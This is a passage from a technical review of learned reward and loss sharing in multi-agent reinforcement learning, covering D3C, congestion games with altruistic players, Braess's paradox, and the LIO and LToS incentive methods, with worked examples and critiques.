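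The derivation requires positive losses whose slopes don't change abruptly. Gemp and colleagues prove that the bound is exact in some games but do not expect it to be tight in general. Splitting the bound among the agents introduces another approximation. Each agent adjusts its own row to lower its own ρ_i and ignores the effect on the other agents' ρ.

One of the games in which the bound is exact helps to explain why an agent would start sharing when it watches only its own mixed loss. The two players' losses are f_1 = x_1 − κx_2 and f_2 = x_2 − κx_1. With κ = 3, a player that lowers its x by 1 reduces its own loss by 1 and raises the other's by 3, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Willis and colleagues used. Suppose each player starts with a loss of 2 and lowers its x by 0.1. Both losses rise to 2.2, so the local price of anarchy is 4.4/4 = 1.1, and ρ_i is also 1.1.

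Because the losses are rising, both players change their weights. A player that passes on a small share of its loss slows the rise in its own loss, mainly because its partner now bears some of the harm that partner causes. Once each player passes on a quarter, neither gains by lowering its x. When they pass on slightly more than that, both losses start to fall and the weights stop changing. The players reach the self-interest level for these stakes, 3/4, without anyone calculating it.

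Gemp and colleagues changed the formula before using it. The logarithm fails for negative losses, and the price of anarchy depends on arbitrary constants in the payoffs, so they removed the logarithm and replaced the correction with a constant, ε. Each agent adjusts its row to reduce

max(0, d/dt f_i^A + ε)

They also tested a version in which each agent tried to slow the rise of its original loss f_i, which seems the natural goal for a self-interested agent. This version worked in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but did not lower the price of anarchy with 3, 5 or 10 players.

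### Win-Stay, Lose-Shift

When ε is zero, an agent keeps its weights while its mixed loss falls and changes them when it rises. Gemp and colleagues call this "Improve-Stay, Suffer-Shift", after Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, an older strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that strategy, a player repeats its last move if the payoff met its aspiration level and otherwise changes its move (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*).

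In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, a player with an aspiration level of 0.5 repeats its move after getting 1.2 or 1 and changes it after 0 or −0.2. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after that. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting until someone made another mistake.

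Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, ran evolutionary simulations in which Win-Stay, Lose-Shift had two advantages over tit-for-tat. It can correct mistakes in this way, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. A Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player that accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 1.2 and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and attracting defectors.

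Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does worse than tit-for-tat against a player that always defects. Neither of its possible payoffs, 0 and −0.2, meets its aspiration level, so it alternates between defecting and cooperating. The defector therefore exploits it every second round, but exploits tit-for-tat only in the first.

D3C applies the rule to sharing weights instead of moves, and to changes in loss instead of its level. An agent with ε at zero would therefore keep its weights when its loss is terrible but steady, as in a group that has settled into mutual defection. A positive ε corrects this by making the agent treat a steady loss as a reason to change. The direction of the change is also harder to find than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player has only one other move, because a D3C agent in a group of five can redistribute its loss in many ways.

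### Learning the weights by trial and error

To find the best direction exactly, an agent must know how every other agent's loss depends on everyone's strategy. Reinforcement learning agents have no such formulas, so Gemp and colleagues gave them a procedure that needs only rewards. Each agent repeats these steps:

1. It shifts its current weights slightly in a random direction and rescales them so that they still sum to 1.
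2. It commits to these trial weights for a random number of episodes, between 5 and 10 in the grid worlds.
3. During the trial, every agent trains its policy on the mixture of rewards that the current trial weights assign to it.
4. At the end, the agent compares its average return with that of the previous trial. If the return fell, it moves its weights in the direction opposite to the random shift, and further for a larger fall. Otherwise it leaves them as they were before the trial.

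Each agent starts by keeping 0.99 of its reward and dividing the remaining 0.01 among the others. It cannot start by keeping all of it, because the update multiplies the weights, so a weight of zero would stay at zero. The method also includes a penalty that grows as an agent keeps less of its own reward, but the researchers set it to zero in every experiment except Coins, where it was tiny, so little pushed the agents back toward selfishness.

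The fourth step describes the procedure when ε is zero, but Gemp and colleagues set ε to 100 for Coins and Cleanup. With that setting, an agent would keep its weights unchanged only if its return rose by more than 100 for each episode of the trial, or at least 500 in total. An episode of Coins lasts 500 steps and a coin is worth 1 point, so practically every trial must have ended with a change. A fall of 10 points over a five-episode trial would have made the change only 2% larger than if the return had stayed the same.

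The agents can still learn, because the random shifts cancel out on average and the weights drift toward mixtures that raised the return. But each automatic move is as large as the original shift, so the weights also wander a lot. Other agents add to the noise because they run their own trials and update their policies at the same time. The procedure cannot distinguish a fall in return caused by the weights an agent has just tried from one caused by something else.

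Each agent broadcasts its reward to all the others at every step, and each must know what share of every other agent's reward it receives. The agents don't need to see one another's policies, observations or network parameters. Broadcasting rewards takes less communication than sharing whole networks, but it requires as many broadcasts as pooling all rewards would. Gemp and colleagues suggest that large groups could share rewards at random, with probabilities given by the weights, or restrict each agent to a few partners, but they tested neither idea. The procedure also doesn't check whether agents report their rewards honestly.

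### Braess's paradox

Gemp and colleagues' first experiment uses a road network in which adding a road makes everyone's journey longer, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Four drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E are narrow, and each takes 10 minutes per driver using it. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. If two drivers take each route, everyone's journey takes 10 × 2 + 45 = 65 minutes.

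Suppose the city now builds a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. A driver can then use both narrow roads and avoid the 45-minute ones. The table shows the drivers switching to the shortcut one by one.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Time via A only | Time via B only | Time via the shortcut | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 65 | – | 260 |
| 1 | 65 | 75 | 50 | 265 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 60 | 270 |
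| 3 | 85 | – | 70 | 295 |
| 4 | – | – | 80 | 320 |

Each driver saves time by switching. The first saves 15 minutes but adds 10 to the journey of each of the two drivers going through B. When all four have switched, everyone takes 80 minutes. Nobody can improve on this alone, since a driver who went back to one of the old routes would take 85. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. Roughgarden uses smoothness to show that it cannot exceed 2.5 in any game of this kind, where the travel time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic.

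With these travel times, the drivers must share most of their losses to keep the 65-minute arrangement. If each driver spreads the shared part evenly over the others, it must keep less than 4/13 (about 31%) of its own loss. That is close to full pooling, where each would keep 25%. If each driver shares only with the two on the other route, it can keep almost 40%, because taking the shortcut slows only those two.

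In this experiment, Gemp and colleagues ran ordinary gradient descent and D3C 1,000 times each from random starting strategies, with agents using exact gradients instead of random trials. Both methods came close to the best total without the shortcut. With it, gradient descent converged to the 80-minute equilibrium, while D3C's average total stayed near the best possible. D3C also produced shorter average journeys on 1,000 randomly generated networks, all built to show the paradox.

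### From the prisoner's dilemma to Cleanup

The other experiments also used self-play, although Gemp and colleagues separately analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which D3C agents face selfish learners. In their ten-player prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses a separate level of cooperation toward each of the other nine, where 0 is full defection. The player choosing a level prefers 0, while the recipient prefers 1. The other eight players also prefer 0, because each player wants the others to defect against one another. Each player's loss is the sum of the squared distances between the actual levels and its preferred levels.

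Nine players want each level to be 0 and only one wants it to be 1, so the best level for the group is 0.1. Selfish learners converge to 0. In 1,000 runs with random starting strategies, D3C reached the optimum with almost no variation. But the possible gain was small, because full defection gives a total loss of 90 and the optimum gives 81, a price of anarchy of 10/9. Gemp and colleagues also list a version with a price of anarchy of 10, but their formula omits a square, and the losses they define again give 10/9. The two-player version is a stronger test because full defection gives twice the optimal total loss. D3C solved it too, and in one run the researchers describe, both players ended up minimising the average of their two losses.

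In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two prey around a ring of six cells. A prey loses 1 point whenever the predator ends up next to it and 0.01 points for each attempt to move. The prey under attack can escape only if the other moves out of its way at the same time, but a selfish prey stays put to save 0.01 points. Gemp and colleagues had each prey start nearer the predator in half of the training episodes, so both could expect to need help equally often. The prey had very simple policies and trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Over 1,000 runs, the median return with D3C approached the maximum, and both prey came to give more weight to the other's reward.

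For the grid worlds, Gemp and colleagues trained neural networks with A2C. They chose D3C's settings using five runs, then averaged results over ten separate runs. In Coins, they compared D3C with fully cooperative agents, which train on the total reward, and with Metric Matching Imitation, an earlier method designed to reciprocate a partner's behaviour. D3C's return came close to that of the cooperative agents.

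The cooperation was not stable, though. In one run, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, then began to steal again, and later returned to cooperating. Both agents' weights moved sharply toward selfishness during the period of stealing. Similar swings occurred under a range of settings. The random wandering of the weights may be partly responsible, since it can make agents less generous to a partner that would have kept cooperating.

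In five-player Cleanup, D3C agents earned more than selfish A2C agents, both as a group and individually. In every run with agents trained on the total reward, two agents cleaned the river and earned nothing from apples, while the other three ate them. The D3C agents took turns cleaning and eating, and all five had a positive return over training.

Turn-taking makes the arrangement easier for a self-interested agent to accept. Under full pooling, an apple counts equally toward an agent's objective no matter who eats it, so an agent that always cleans loses nothing by that objective. An agent that keeps more of its own reward has a reason to go back to the orchard. Gemp and colleagues did not test this explanation. In a different version of the game, however, the agents that Willis and colleagues trained with fixed sharing did end up with a permanent cleaner.

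Gemp and colleagues also tried D3C on a smaller version of Cleanup that other researchers had used to test LIO, a method in which agents learn to reward each other. D3C did nearly as well as possible, but so did plain A2C, so we can learn little from this result about the value of sharing.

### What D3C does not guarantee

As Gemp and colleagues state the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem from economics, no mechanism can always produce the best total, balance its budget, make everyone want to join and leave no one with a reason to deviate, all at once. Of these four properties, D3C guarantees only the balanced budget.

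The evidence that agents would want to join comes from experiments with symmetric games, where learning to share left them better off in the long run. An agent in a privileged position might not benefit. Gemp and colleagues prove that, under narrow conditions, the agents settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. The strategies must be unconstrained, and each agent's own strategy must affect the curvature of every loss more strongly than its interactions with all the other strategies combined. Even then, the equilibrium is for the game with mixed losses, so an agent that could take back its share might still gain by doing so.

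D3C does not always minimise the total loss. In another example from Gemp and colleagues, the first player's loss is x_1² and the second's is x_2² − 1.1x_1². Increasing x_1 always lowers the total, so agents that minimise it would push the first player's loss toward infinity to reduce the second's. D3C stopped with losses of about 1.08 and −1.16. The researchers regard this as an advantage because it limits how much one agent sacrifices for a small gain to the group.

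Because the rule uses only local information, agents can also settle on an outcome that is not the best available. Gemp and colleagues give an example with two agents that already pool all their losses. One pair of matching choices gives a total loss of −1, another gives −0.75, and a mismatch gives 0. From roughly two fifths of random starting points, gradient descent ends at the worse match. Neither agent can reduce the total loss by changing only its own choice, and their losses are no longer rising, so D3C does not adjust the weights.

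Willis and colleagues make the broader criticism that even a price of anarchy of 1 may not be enough. In a pure coordination game, every Nash equilibrium can give the best total, but if there are several equilibria, the players may still miscoordinate by choosing strategies from different ones. The stricter requirement behind Willis and colleagues' self-interest level avoids this. They also point out that D3C agents earned less total reward than fully cooperative agents in the grid worlds.

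Progress was slowest in HarvestPatch, a game from McKee and colleagues in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies if agents pick too many of its apples. D3C still raised the group's reward above that of selfish A2C agents. Gemp and colleagues don't identify the cause of the slow progress. Part of the reason is probably that each trial gives an agent only one noisy number for adjusting its weights for the whole group. If the agent's return falls, it can't tell from that number which of the others was responsible.

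## Loss-sharing when some players refuse to share

D3C's experiments used self-play, but Gemp and colleagues also consider groups in which some players stay out of the scheme, under the heading "Cooperation Robust to Mavericks". They give a short proof that when D3C agents and selfish players meet in the many-player prisoner's dilemma, the D3C agents end up with strictly lower losses (Proposition E.1).

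The opposite happened to an altruist with a fixed prosocial weight in the two-player game, where it lost 0.2 a round while its selfish partner gained 1.2. But much of the difference between the two results comes from the game, not from D3C.

### One defector among four players

This is the game from the previous section in which players set a separate level of cooperation toward each of the others, now with four players instead of ten. When a player chooses a level of x toward another, the recipient loses (x − 1)² and everyone else loses x², including the player who chose it. If all four set their levels to 0, as selfish players do, each loses 1 for every player who defects against it, or 3 in total.

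Now suppose that one player defects, while the other three run D3C and learn to minimise their combined loss. When one of the three sets a level toward another, the recipient would like it to be 1 and the other two would like it to be 0, so the best level for the trio is 1/3. Nobody in the trio benefits from cooperating with the defector, so those levels stay at 0. Each cooperator then loses

- 1 because the defector defects against it,
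- 2 × (2/3)² = 0.89 because its two partners cooperate with it only partly, and
- 4 × (1/3)² = 0.44 from the two levels it sets toward its partners and the two they set toward each other.

This adds up to 2.33. The defector loses 3 because nobody cooperates with it and another 6 × (1/3)² = 0.67 because the others cooperate among themselves, for a total of 3.67. The same calculation gives the losses for other numbers of D3C agents.

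| D3C agents among the four players | Loss of each D3C agent | Loss of each defector | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 10.67 |
| 4 | 2.25 | – | 9 |

With k D3C agents, each of them loses (k − 1)/k less than under full defection, and each defector loses (k − 1)/k more. A lone D3C agent does no better or worse than under full defection, because nobody shares losses with it and it ends up defecting like the rest. An altruist that minimised the whole group's loss would set a level of 1/4 toward each of the other three and lose 3.19 if they all defected.

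Gemp and colleagues assume that the defectors' strategies are fixed and that the D3C agents converge to the best outcome for their subgroup. The first assumption is mild here, since a selfish player has no reason to choose any level but 0. The second is less certain, and they report no training runs that mix defectors with D3C agents.

### Why the defector cannot free-ride

The trio can leave the defector out because each act of cooperation has a specific recipient. Cooperation also harms everyone except that recipient, so the defector cannot free-ride. The defector loses 0.67 more than it would if the other three defected against one another. It could cut its loss from 3.67 to 2.25 by joining the trio.

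The incentives are reversed in a public good. In the earlier public goods game, a free-rider still did better than contributors who shared only with one another, because it kept its part of the pot. Proposition E.1 therefore does not extend to public goods or to Cleanup.

D3C's sharing rule does carry over. An agent's objective includes another agent's loss only if the other agent hands over part of it. A selfish player keeps its whole loss, so no other agent trains on it. The D3C agents don't have to detect the defection or judge the player responsible. By contrast, an agent with a fixed prosocial weight counts the free-rider's reward as heavily as anyone else's.

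This has the same effect on the D3C agents' objectives as selective withdrawal, although they never gave any weight to the defector's loss in the first place. It also doesn't reduce their cooperation with each other.

### An agent that shares its losses and still defects

The protection is incomplete because an agent can hand over a loss without cooperating. Gemp and colleagues point out that a real market would let agents negotiate and opt out, whereas in D3C the agent that passes on its loss "is always able to force a transaction".

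A two-player version of the same game shows how an agent could abuse this. Player 1 hands half of its loss to player 2, ignores any loss that player 2 hands back, and always defects. Player 2 follows the D3C rules and trains on its own loss plus half of player 1's, so it chooses its level of cooperation x to minimise x² + 0.5(x − 1)², which gives x = 1/3. Player 1 then loses 0.44 and player 2 loses 1.11, whereas each would lose 1 if both defected. If player 1 hands over almost all of its loss, player 2 raises x to nearly 1/2, and their losses become about 0.25 and 1.25.

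Player 2 cannot defend itself within the scheme, because it controls only what happens to its own loss, and passing that loss to a player who ignores it changes nothing. Gemp and colleagues do not analyse this kind of agent. Their selfish players are easier to deal with because they neither pass on their own losses nor respond to those of others.

If a transfer of reward required the recipient's agreement, an agent could refuse to take on the losses of a partner that keeps defecting. Willis and colleagues distinguish between donating reward to others, as in their own scheme, and acquiring a stake in others' rewards through trade, which an agent could turn down. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) uses trade, arguing that an agent that receives only its own reward is exposed to substantial risk.

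### Do the weights respond to how others behave?

The selfish players in Proposition E.1 never share, so the D3C agents have no earlier generosity to withdraw. Coins is better for studying a response, because both agents' weights swung toward selfishness during a period of stealing and they later cooperated again. To test whether the two agents' weights moved together, Gemp and colleagues correlated the changes in each agent's weights from one point in training to the next with the partner's changes, and found coefficients between 0.19 and 0.34. These were more extreme than any they got from reshuffled trajectories, with an overall p-value of 0.018.

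The synchrony is probably real, but it is weak evidence of reciprocity. Stealing lowers both agents' returns, and each agent adjusts its weights when its own return falls, so the weights could move together even if neither agent was responding to its partner in particular. The correlation is also weak, at 0.34, and accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

Withdrawing a gift is an odd way to retaliate under D3C, too, because an owner that responds to theft by keeping more of its reward gives the thief less reason to stop. A thief gains 1 point and costs the owner 2, so stealing stops being worthwhile once the fraction of its reward that the owner gives the thief is more than half the fraction that the thief keeps of its own. If both agents keep more than two thirds of their reward, stealing is worthwhile for both. This may help explain why the agents repeatedly stopped cooperating, although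 Gemp and colleagues did not test it.

Selectivity was clearer in a simulated election. Four candidates are split evenly between two parties, and only one party can win. Candidates who run negative advertisements against a rival in their own party damage the party's chances in the final vote, so the two candidates in each party face a prisoner's dilemma. Ideally, they would cooperate with each other and still compete with the other party.

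After 1,000 training steps, each candidate kept about 0.46 of its own loss, gave another 0.46 to its party colleague, and gave about 0.04 to each of its two opponents. Each pair was therefore minimising nearly the same objective, and Gemp and colleagues argue that this makes the pair mathematically equivalent to a single agent. They also examined how the candidates' strategies affected one another during learning and found that the parties were still competing. This competition would have disappeared if all four candidates had minimised the total loss.

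The agents found these teams without being told who belonged to which party. A method in which each agent gives the same gift to everyone in a fixed peer group could not have done this. However, the weights reflect shared interests rather than good behavior. None of the four candidates was a free-rider, so the experiment shows that D3C agents can share selectively, but not that they would stop sharing with an agent that began to exploit them.

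### When a few cooperators make the total worse

Sharing losses can help the agents that share without reducing the group's total loss. In the table above, two D3C agents among four players each lose 0.5 less, but the two defectors each lose 0.5 more, so the total stays at 12. In a group of ten, three D3C agents would each lose 0.67 less and the seven defectors would each lose 0.67 more, so the total would rise from 90 to 92.67. The total falls only if the D3C agents are in the majority.

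Game theorists have studied a similar question in road traffic, where some drivers are altruistic and the rest are selfish. The question has become more practical because a designer could program self-driving cars to be altruistic. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) studies such a mixture. The altruists in the models below have fixed preferences, count the delay they cause to every other driver, including selfish ones, and make no transfers.

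Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, asked how much harm such altruists can do. "Nonatomic" means there are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on traffic. A selfish driver takes the route with the shortest travel time, while an altruist minimizes the sum of their own travel time and the extra delay they cause everyone else on the route.

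The worst case can occur with as few as three parallel roads. The numbers here are scaled up to 200 drivers, 100 of whom cannot use the bottom road.

| Road | Travel time | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Always 20 minutes | Everyone |
| Middle | 10 minutes with 100 drivers, and proportional to traffic | Everyone |
| Bottom | Always 10 minutes | Only 100 of the drivers |

If everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers take the middle road, the others take the bottom road, and every journey takes 10 minutes. Suppose the restricted drivers become altruists. An altruist on the middle road spends 10 minutes there and adds 0.1 minutes to each of about 100 other journeys, so it counts the trip as 20 minutes. The top road also counts as 20, and if it were slightly faster, all the altruists would prefer it. When they move there, the selfish drivers leave the bottom road and fill the middle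 one until it takes 10 minutes again. The altruists now spend 20 minutes on the road and the selfish drivers still spend 10, so the average has risen from 10 minutes to 15 without shortening anyone's journey.

Brown proved that no network in a broad class can do worse than this. The class consists of series-parallel networks, which one can build by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. If travel times are polynomials in the amount of traffic, with degree at most p, the total can exceed the all-selfish total by a factor of at most

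1 + p × (the fraction of altruists or the fraction of selfish drivers, whichever is smaller)

The harm therefore peaks when half of the traffic is altruistic. With few altruists, few drivers make pointless detours, and with few selfish drivers, there aren't enough to fill the space the altruists leave. For linear travel times (p = 1), the maximum is 1.5. This exceeds 4/3, the highest possible ratio of total travel time in all-selfish traffic to the best possible total on such roads. Altruists can cause more harm than that whenever they make up between a third and two thirds of the traffic. The bound is higher on roads where congestion builds up more steeply, reaching 3 for polynomials of degree 4.

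### When altruists are sure to help

In the three-road example, the altruists go wrong because they can't use the bottom road. If they could, they would move there instead of to the top road, and the average journey would still take 10 minutes. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, turned this observation into a guarantee. Replacing selfish drivers with altruists never increases the total travel time if

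- the network is series-parallel,
- altruistic and selfish drivers can use the same routes, and
- drivers can use every route that the roads physically allow.

Hill and Brown call a network that meets the last condition "Braess-resistant", because closing a route can recreate Braess's paradox in a network that otherwise appears free of it. In their example, altruistic and selfish drivers have the same options, but nobody can turn from one particular road onto another. When everyone is selfish, two units of traffic divide equally between two routes, for a total travel time of 4. When half the drivers become altruists, the altruists move to a slower road that nobody else uses. The selfish drivers then switch to a route that combines one road from each of the two original routes. Both of those roads stay as full as before, and the total travel time rises to 5.

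The guarantee doesn't cover the Braess network from the D3C experiments, which is not series-parallel. The total journey time there still falls with each driver that turns altruistic and gives up the shortcut. But the first altruist takes 85 minutes while each of the three selfish drivers takes 70, so an altruist can be exploited even when it helps the group.

### Why more altruism can allow worse outcomes

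With many tiny drivers, traffic flows optimally if everyone is altruistic. With a small number of players, even that may not be true. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied congestion games in which each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of using each resource increases linearly with the number of users. A player gives weight 1 − α to its own cost and α to the whole group's cost. If all players have the same α, the price of anarchy is

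(5 + 4α) ÷ (2 + α)

The bound on the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 when everyone is selfish to 3 when everyone is fully altruistic. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had derived the formula for this bound earlier, and Chen and colleagues found a small game that reaches it exactly.

For full altruists, the game has three players and six resources. Each user's cost is twice the number of users on three high-cost resources, and equal to the number of users on three low-cost ones. In the best arrangement, each player has one resource of each kind to itself, for a total cost of 2 + 1 = 3. In the worst equilibrium, each player uses two high-cost resources and one low-cost resource. Two players share each high-cost resource, so each player's total cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

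If only one player switched to its better option, it would share a high-cost resource with both other players and a low-cost resource with one of them, for a cost of 6 + 2 = 8. This is 1 less than its current cost, so a selfish player would switch. But the switch would raise the other two players' combined cost by 1, leaving the total unchanged. A full altruist therefore has no reason to switch, and all three players can remain at three times the best possible cost.

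The price of anarchy measures only the worst equilibrium. Concern for others can stabilise both bad arrangements that selfish players would abandon and good ones that they would undermine. Chen and colleagues show that the best equilibrium has a total cost of at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, a bound that improves as altruism increases.

The trap can be much worse when players split the fixed cost of a shared facility. Suppose four players with α = 0.5 all use a facility that costs 8, when another would cost only 1. Each pays 2. A player that moved to the cheaper facility would pay 1, but the other three would still pay 8 between them, raising the group's total to 9. The player counts both options as costing 5, so it has no reason to move. As α approaches 1, the worst case grows without limit.

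The players in both examples could escape by moving together. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) examines how much joint decision-making altruistic players need before they outperform selfish ones. Changing only what each player maximises is not enough, because even the best-designed individual objective lowers the price of anarchy in these linear games only to about 2.012.

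Altruism works much better when each player uses just one resource and everyone chooses from the same set. If a fraction a of the players are full altruists and the rest are selfish, Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most

(4 − 2a) ÷ (3 − a)

The price of anarchy falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1 when everyone is altruistic. In this simpler game, an altruist can relieve an overcrowded resource by moving to a less crowded one, without side effects elsewhere. The proof shows that a resource with at least one altruist on it is never more crowded than in some optimal arrangement, so only resources used exclusively by selfish players can be overcrowded. The result holds only if each player makes a definite choice. If players choose at random, they may collide by chance, and the price of anarchy is at least 2 no matter how altruistic they are.

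The table compares these results, using the worst equilibrium total divided by the best possible total. Costs are linear in every case.

| Game | All selfish | Partly altruistic | All fully altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few players, each choosing one resource from the same set | 1.33 | At most 1.2 (half are altruists) | 1 |
| A few players, each using several resources | 2.5 | 2.8 (everyone has α = 0.5) | 3 |
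| Many tiny drivers, some unable to use every road | 1.33 | At least 1.5 (half are altruists) | 1 |

In Brown's three-road example, each driver also chooses a single road. The example gives the opposite result from the single-resource game mainly because the altruists can't use all the roads.

### Caring only about those who share

The altruists in the three-road example make room for drivers who give nothing in return. D3C agents would behave differently if the selfish drivers kept all their losses, because the agents would then count only the delays they caused one another. Suppose 60 such agents were on the middle road, with 40 selfish drivers filling the remaining space. Each agent would count a trip on that road as 10 minutes plus 0.1 minutes for each of the 60 agents, or 16 minutes, which is better than 20 on the top road. More agents would return to the middle road until all 100 were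 there. The selfish drivers would go back to the bottom road, and every journey would take 10 minutes again.

Selective concern can also make outcomes much worse. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) studies games in which a matrix, like D3C's, specifies how much each player cares about each of the others. If no player weighs another's cost more heavily than their own, the price of anarchy is 17/3, or about 5.7. That is almost twice the value for universal altruism and more than twice the value for selfishness. If players can care more about someone else than about themselves, the price of anarchy has no upper bound.

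D3C allows an agent to weigh another's loss more heavily than its own, because each agent's partners decide how much of their losses to pass to it. One candidate in the election gave its colleague's loss a weight of 0.464 and its own 0.460. The value of 17/3 is the worst case across all patterns of concern that meet Bilò's restriction, so a single closed group of sharers might do better. But the worst case can occur even when concern is mutual and all-or-nothing, so that players count some others' costs as fully as their own and ignore everyone else's. The two parties in D3C's election came close to this pattern.

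## Agents that learn what to pay each other: LIO, LToS and DRIVE

A D3C agent changes how it divides its losses when its own mixed loss stops falling, without predicting how a particular share will affect a particular partner's behavior. In the three methods below, transfers have a more definite purpose. A LIO agent gives reward to others to encourage behavior that raises its own return. An LToS agent divides its reward to raise the group's total. DRIVE agents compare rewards, and the better-off compensate the worse-off. These purposes largely determine how an agent treats a co-player that accepts the transfer and keeps free-riding.

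### LIO: paying for the next learning step

Agents can pay each other through a "give reward" action added to the game, but reinforcement learning often fails to teach them when to use it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. An agent learns from the rewards that follow an action within the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes several episodes. The payer therefore gives up reward long before it sees any benefit.

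Their method, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), gives each agent a second neural network, separate from its policy. This incentive function takes the agent's observation and everyone else's actions, and outputs a payment to each of the others, between zero and a maximum that the designer sets. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each recipient j adds the payments to its game reward and updates its policy parameters from θ_j to θ̂_j.
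2. The agents play another episode with the updated policies. Each payer i then adjusts the parameters η_i of its incentive function to increase its own game return in the new episode, minus α times what it paid in the first.

The payer's gradient is

sum over recipients j of (effect of η_i on θ̂_j) × (effect of θ̂_j on i's game return) − α × (effect of η_i on i's payments)

The first factor measures how far the payment moves the recipient's policy, and the second measures what that movement is worth to the payer.

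In Yang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A player always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so a recipient becomes more cooperative whenever the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1. The recipient's cooperation is always worth 2 to the payer, so the payer keeps raising the payment for cooperating and lowering the payment for defecting. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents end up cooperating.

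To compute the first factor, a payer needs to know the other agents' policy parameters and how they learn. The researchers also built a decentralised version in which each payer fits a model of its partner's policy and predicts the partner's next update. This version still needs the partner's observations and rewards, and it learned more slowly.

### Who bears the cost of a LIO payment

LIO counts the cost of a payment only in the objective of the payer's incentive function, weighted by α. The cost is not deducted from the payer's reward, so the payer's policy never learns from it. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy shouldn't be penalized for the output of a separate network. Without the deduction, however, LIO is not budget-balanced, and Gemp and colleagues object that the source of the extra reward is unexplained.

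The weight α is also hard to set. If it is too large, payments fall to zero before any agent has learned from them, and if it is zero, nothing discourages pointless payments. Yang and colleagues used 0.0001 in Cleanup and zero in the prisoner's dilemma, and their proof also leaves out the cost. Paying out of one's own reward could still make sense in the prisoner's dilemma, since a payment of just over 1 is enough to get the other player to cooperate, which is worth 2 to the payer. But the experiment allowed payments of up to 3, more than a player spending its own reward would ever want to make.

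LIO agents can themselves free-ride. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary policy-gradient learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner cooperated in return for payment and the LIO agent defected. Their joint reward was close to −3 a round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. If the LIO agent had paid just over 1 from its own reward, it would have ended with about −1 and its partner with about −2. Mutual defection would also have given the partner −2, so the LIO agent would have kept almost all the gain from cooperation.

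In the Escape Room, a game that Yang and colleagues designed, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and an agent loses 1 for moving to the lever. In an asymmetric version, only one agent can use the door, and the other can stay put and get 0. A LIO agent taught an ordinary learner to pull the lever, but the learner's average reward was below zero even with the payments. Once the learner regularly pulled the lever, it explored less and kept pulling when the payment no longer made up for that loss. Recipients cannot refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing payments.

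If a co-player has a fixed policy, incentives can't change its behaviour, and the first factor in the gradient is zero. Only the cost term remains, so the incentives should shrink, though very slowly when α is 0.0001. The decentralised version is less safe because it assumes that every co-player learns from reward, and it would keep predicting a response that never comes.

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this in a two-player Cleanup, where one LIO agent had become a harvester and paid the other to clean. At intervals during training, they measured what the harvester paid three scripted agents. One cleaned the river, one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one moved in the river without cleaning. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the harvester paid the successful cleaner significantly more than the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also paid for misses,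 probably because its real partner no longer missed and the network had "forgotten" the difference.

The harvester could therefore tell useful work from useless work for a while. But it met the scripted agents only during these checks and did not learn from them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a LIO agent would gradually stop rewarding a persistent free-rider.

### LToS: dividing reward to raise the total

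Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, study a different problem, in which the agents form a network, such as a city's traffic lights, and the designer wants the highest total reward. In LToS (learning to share), each agent divides its reward between itself and its neighbours with weights that sum to 1. This is D3C's mixing matrix limited to neighbours, and it is budget-balanced. Unlike a D3C agent, an LToS agent can choose new weights at every time step.

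Each agent has two policies. The high-level policy φ looks at the current observation and chooses how much reward to give to whom. The low-level policy π looks at the observation and the weights the agent receives from its neighbours, and chooses an action. The two levels have different objectives:

maximise over φ: J_φ(π*(φ)), the total reward of all agents

where π*(φ) are the policies that the agents settle on when each maximises its own reward after sharing

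Solving this exactly would mean retraining every low-level policy after each change in the weights. Yi and colleagues instead let each agent learn its own weights separately, use policies updated by one gradient step in place of fully trained ones, and alternate between training the two levels. They also drop the second-derivative term, which describes how a change in the weights alters the neighbours' next learning step, an effect LIO depends on. LToS can omit this term because a neighbour's low-level policy takes the weights as an input, so the neighbour can react to shared reward immediately. This works only if the neighbour also runs LToS.

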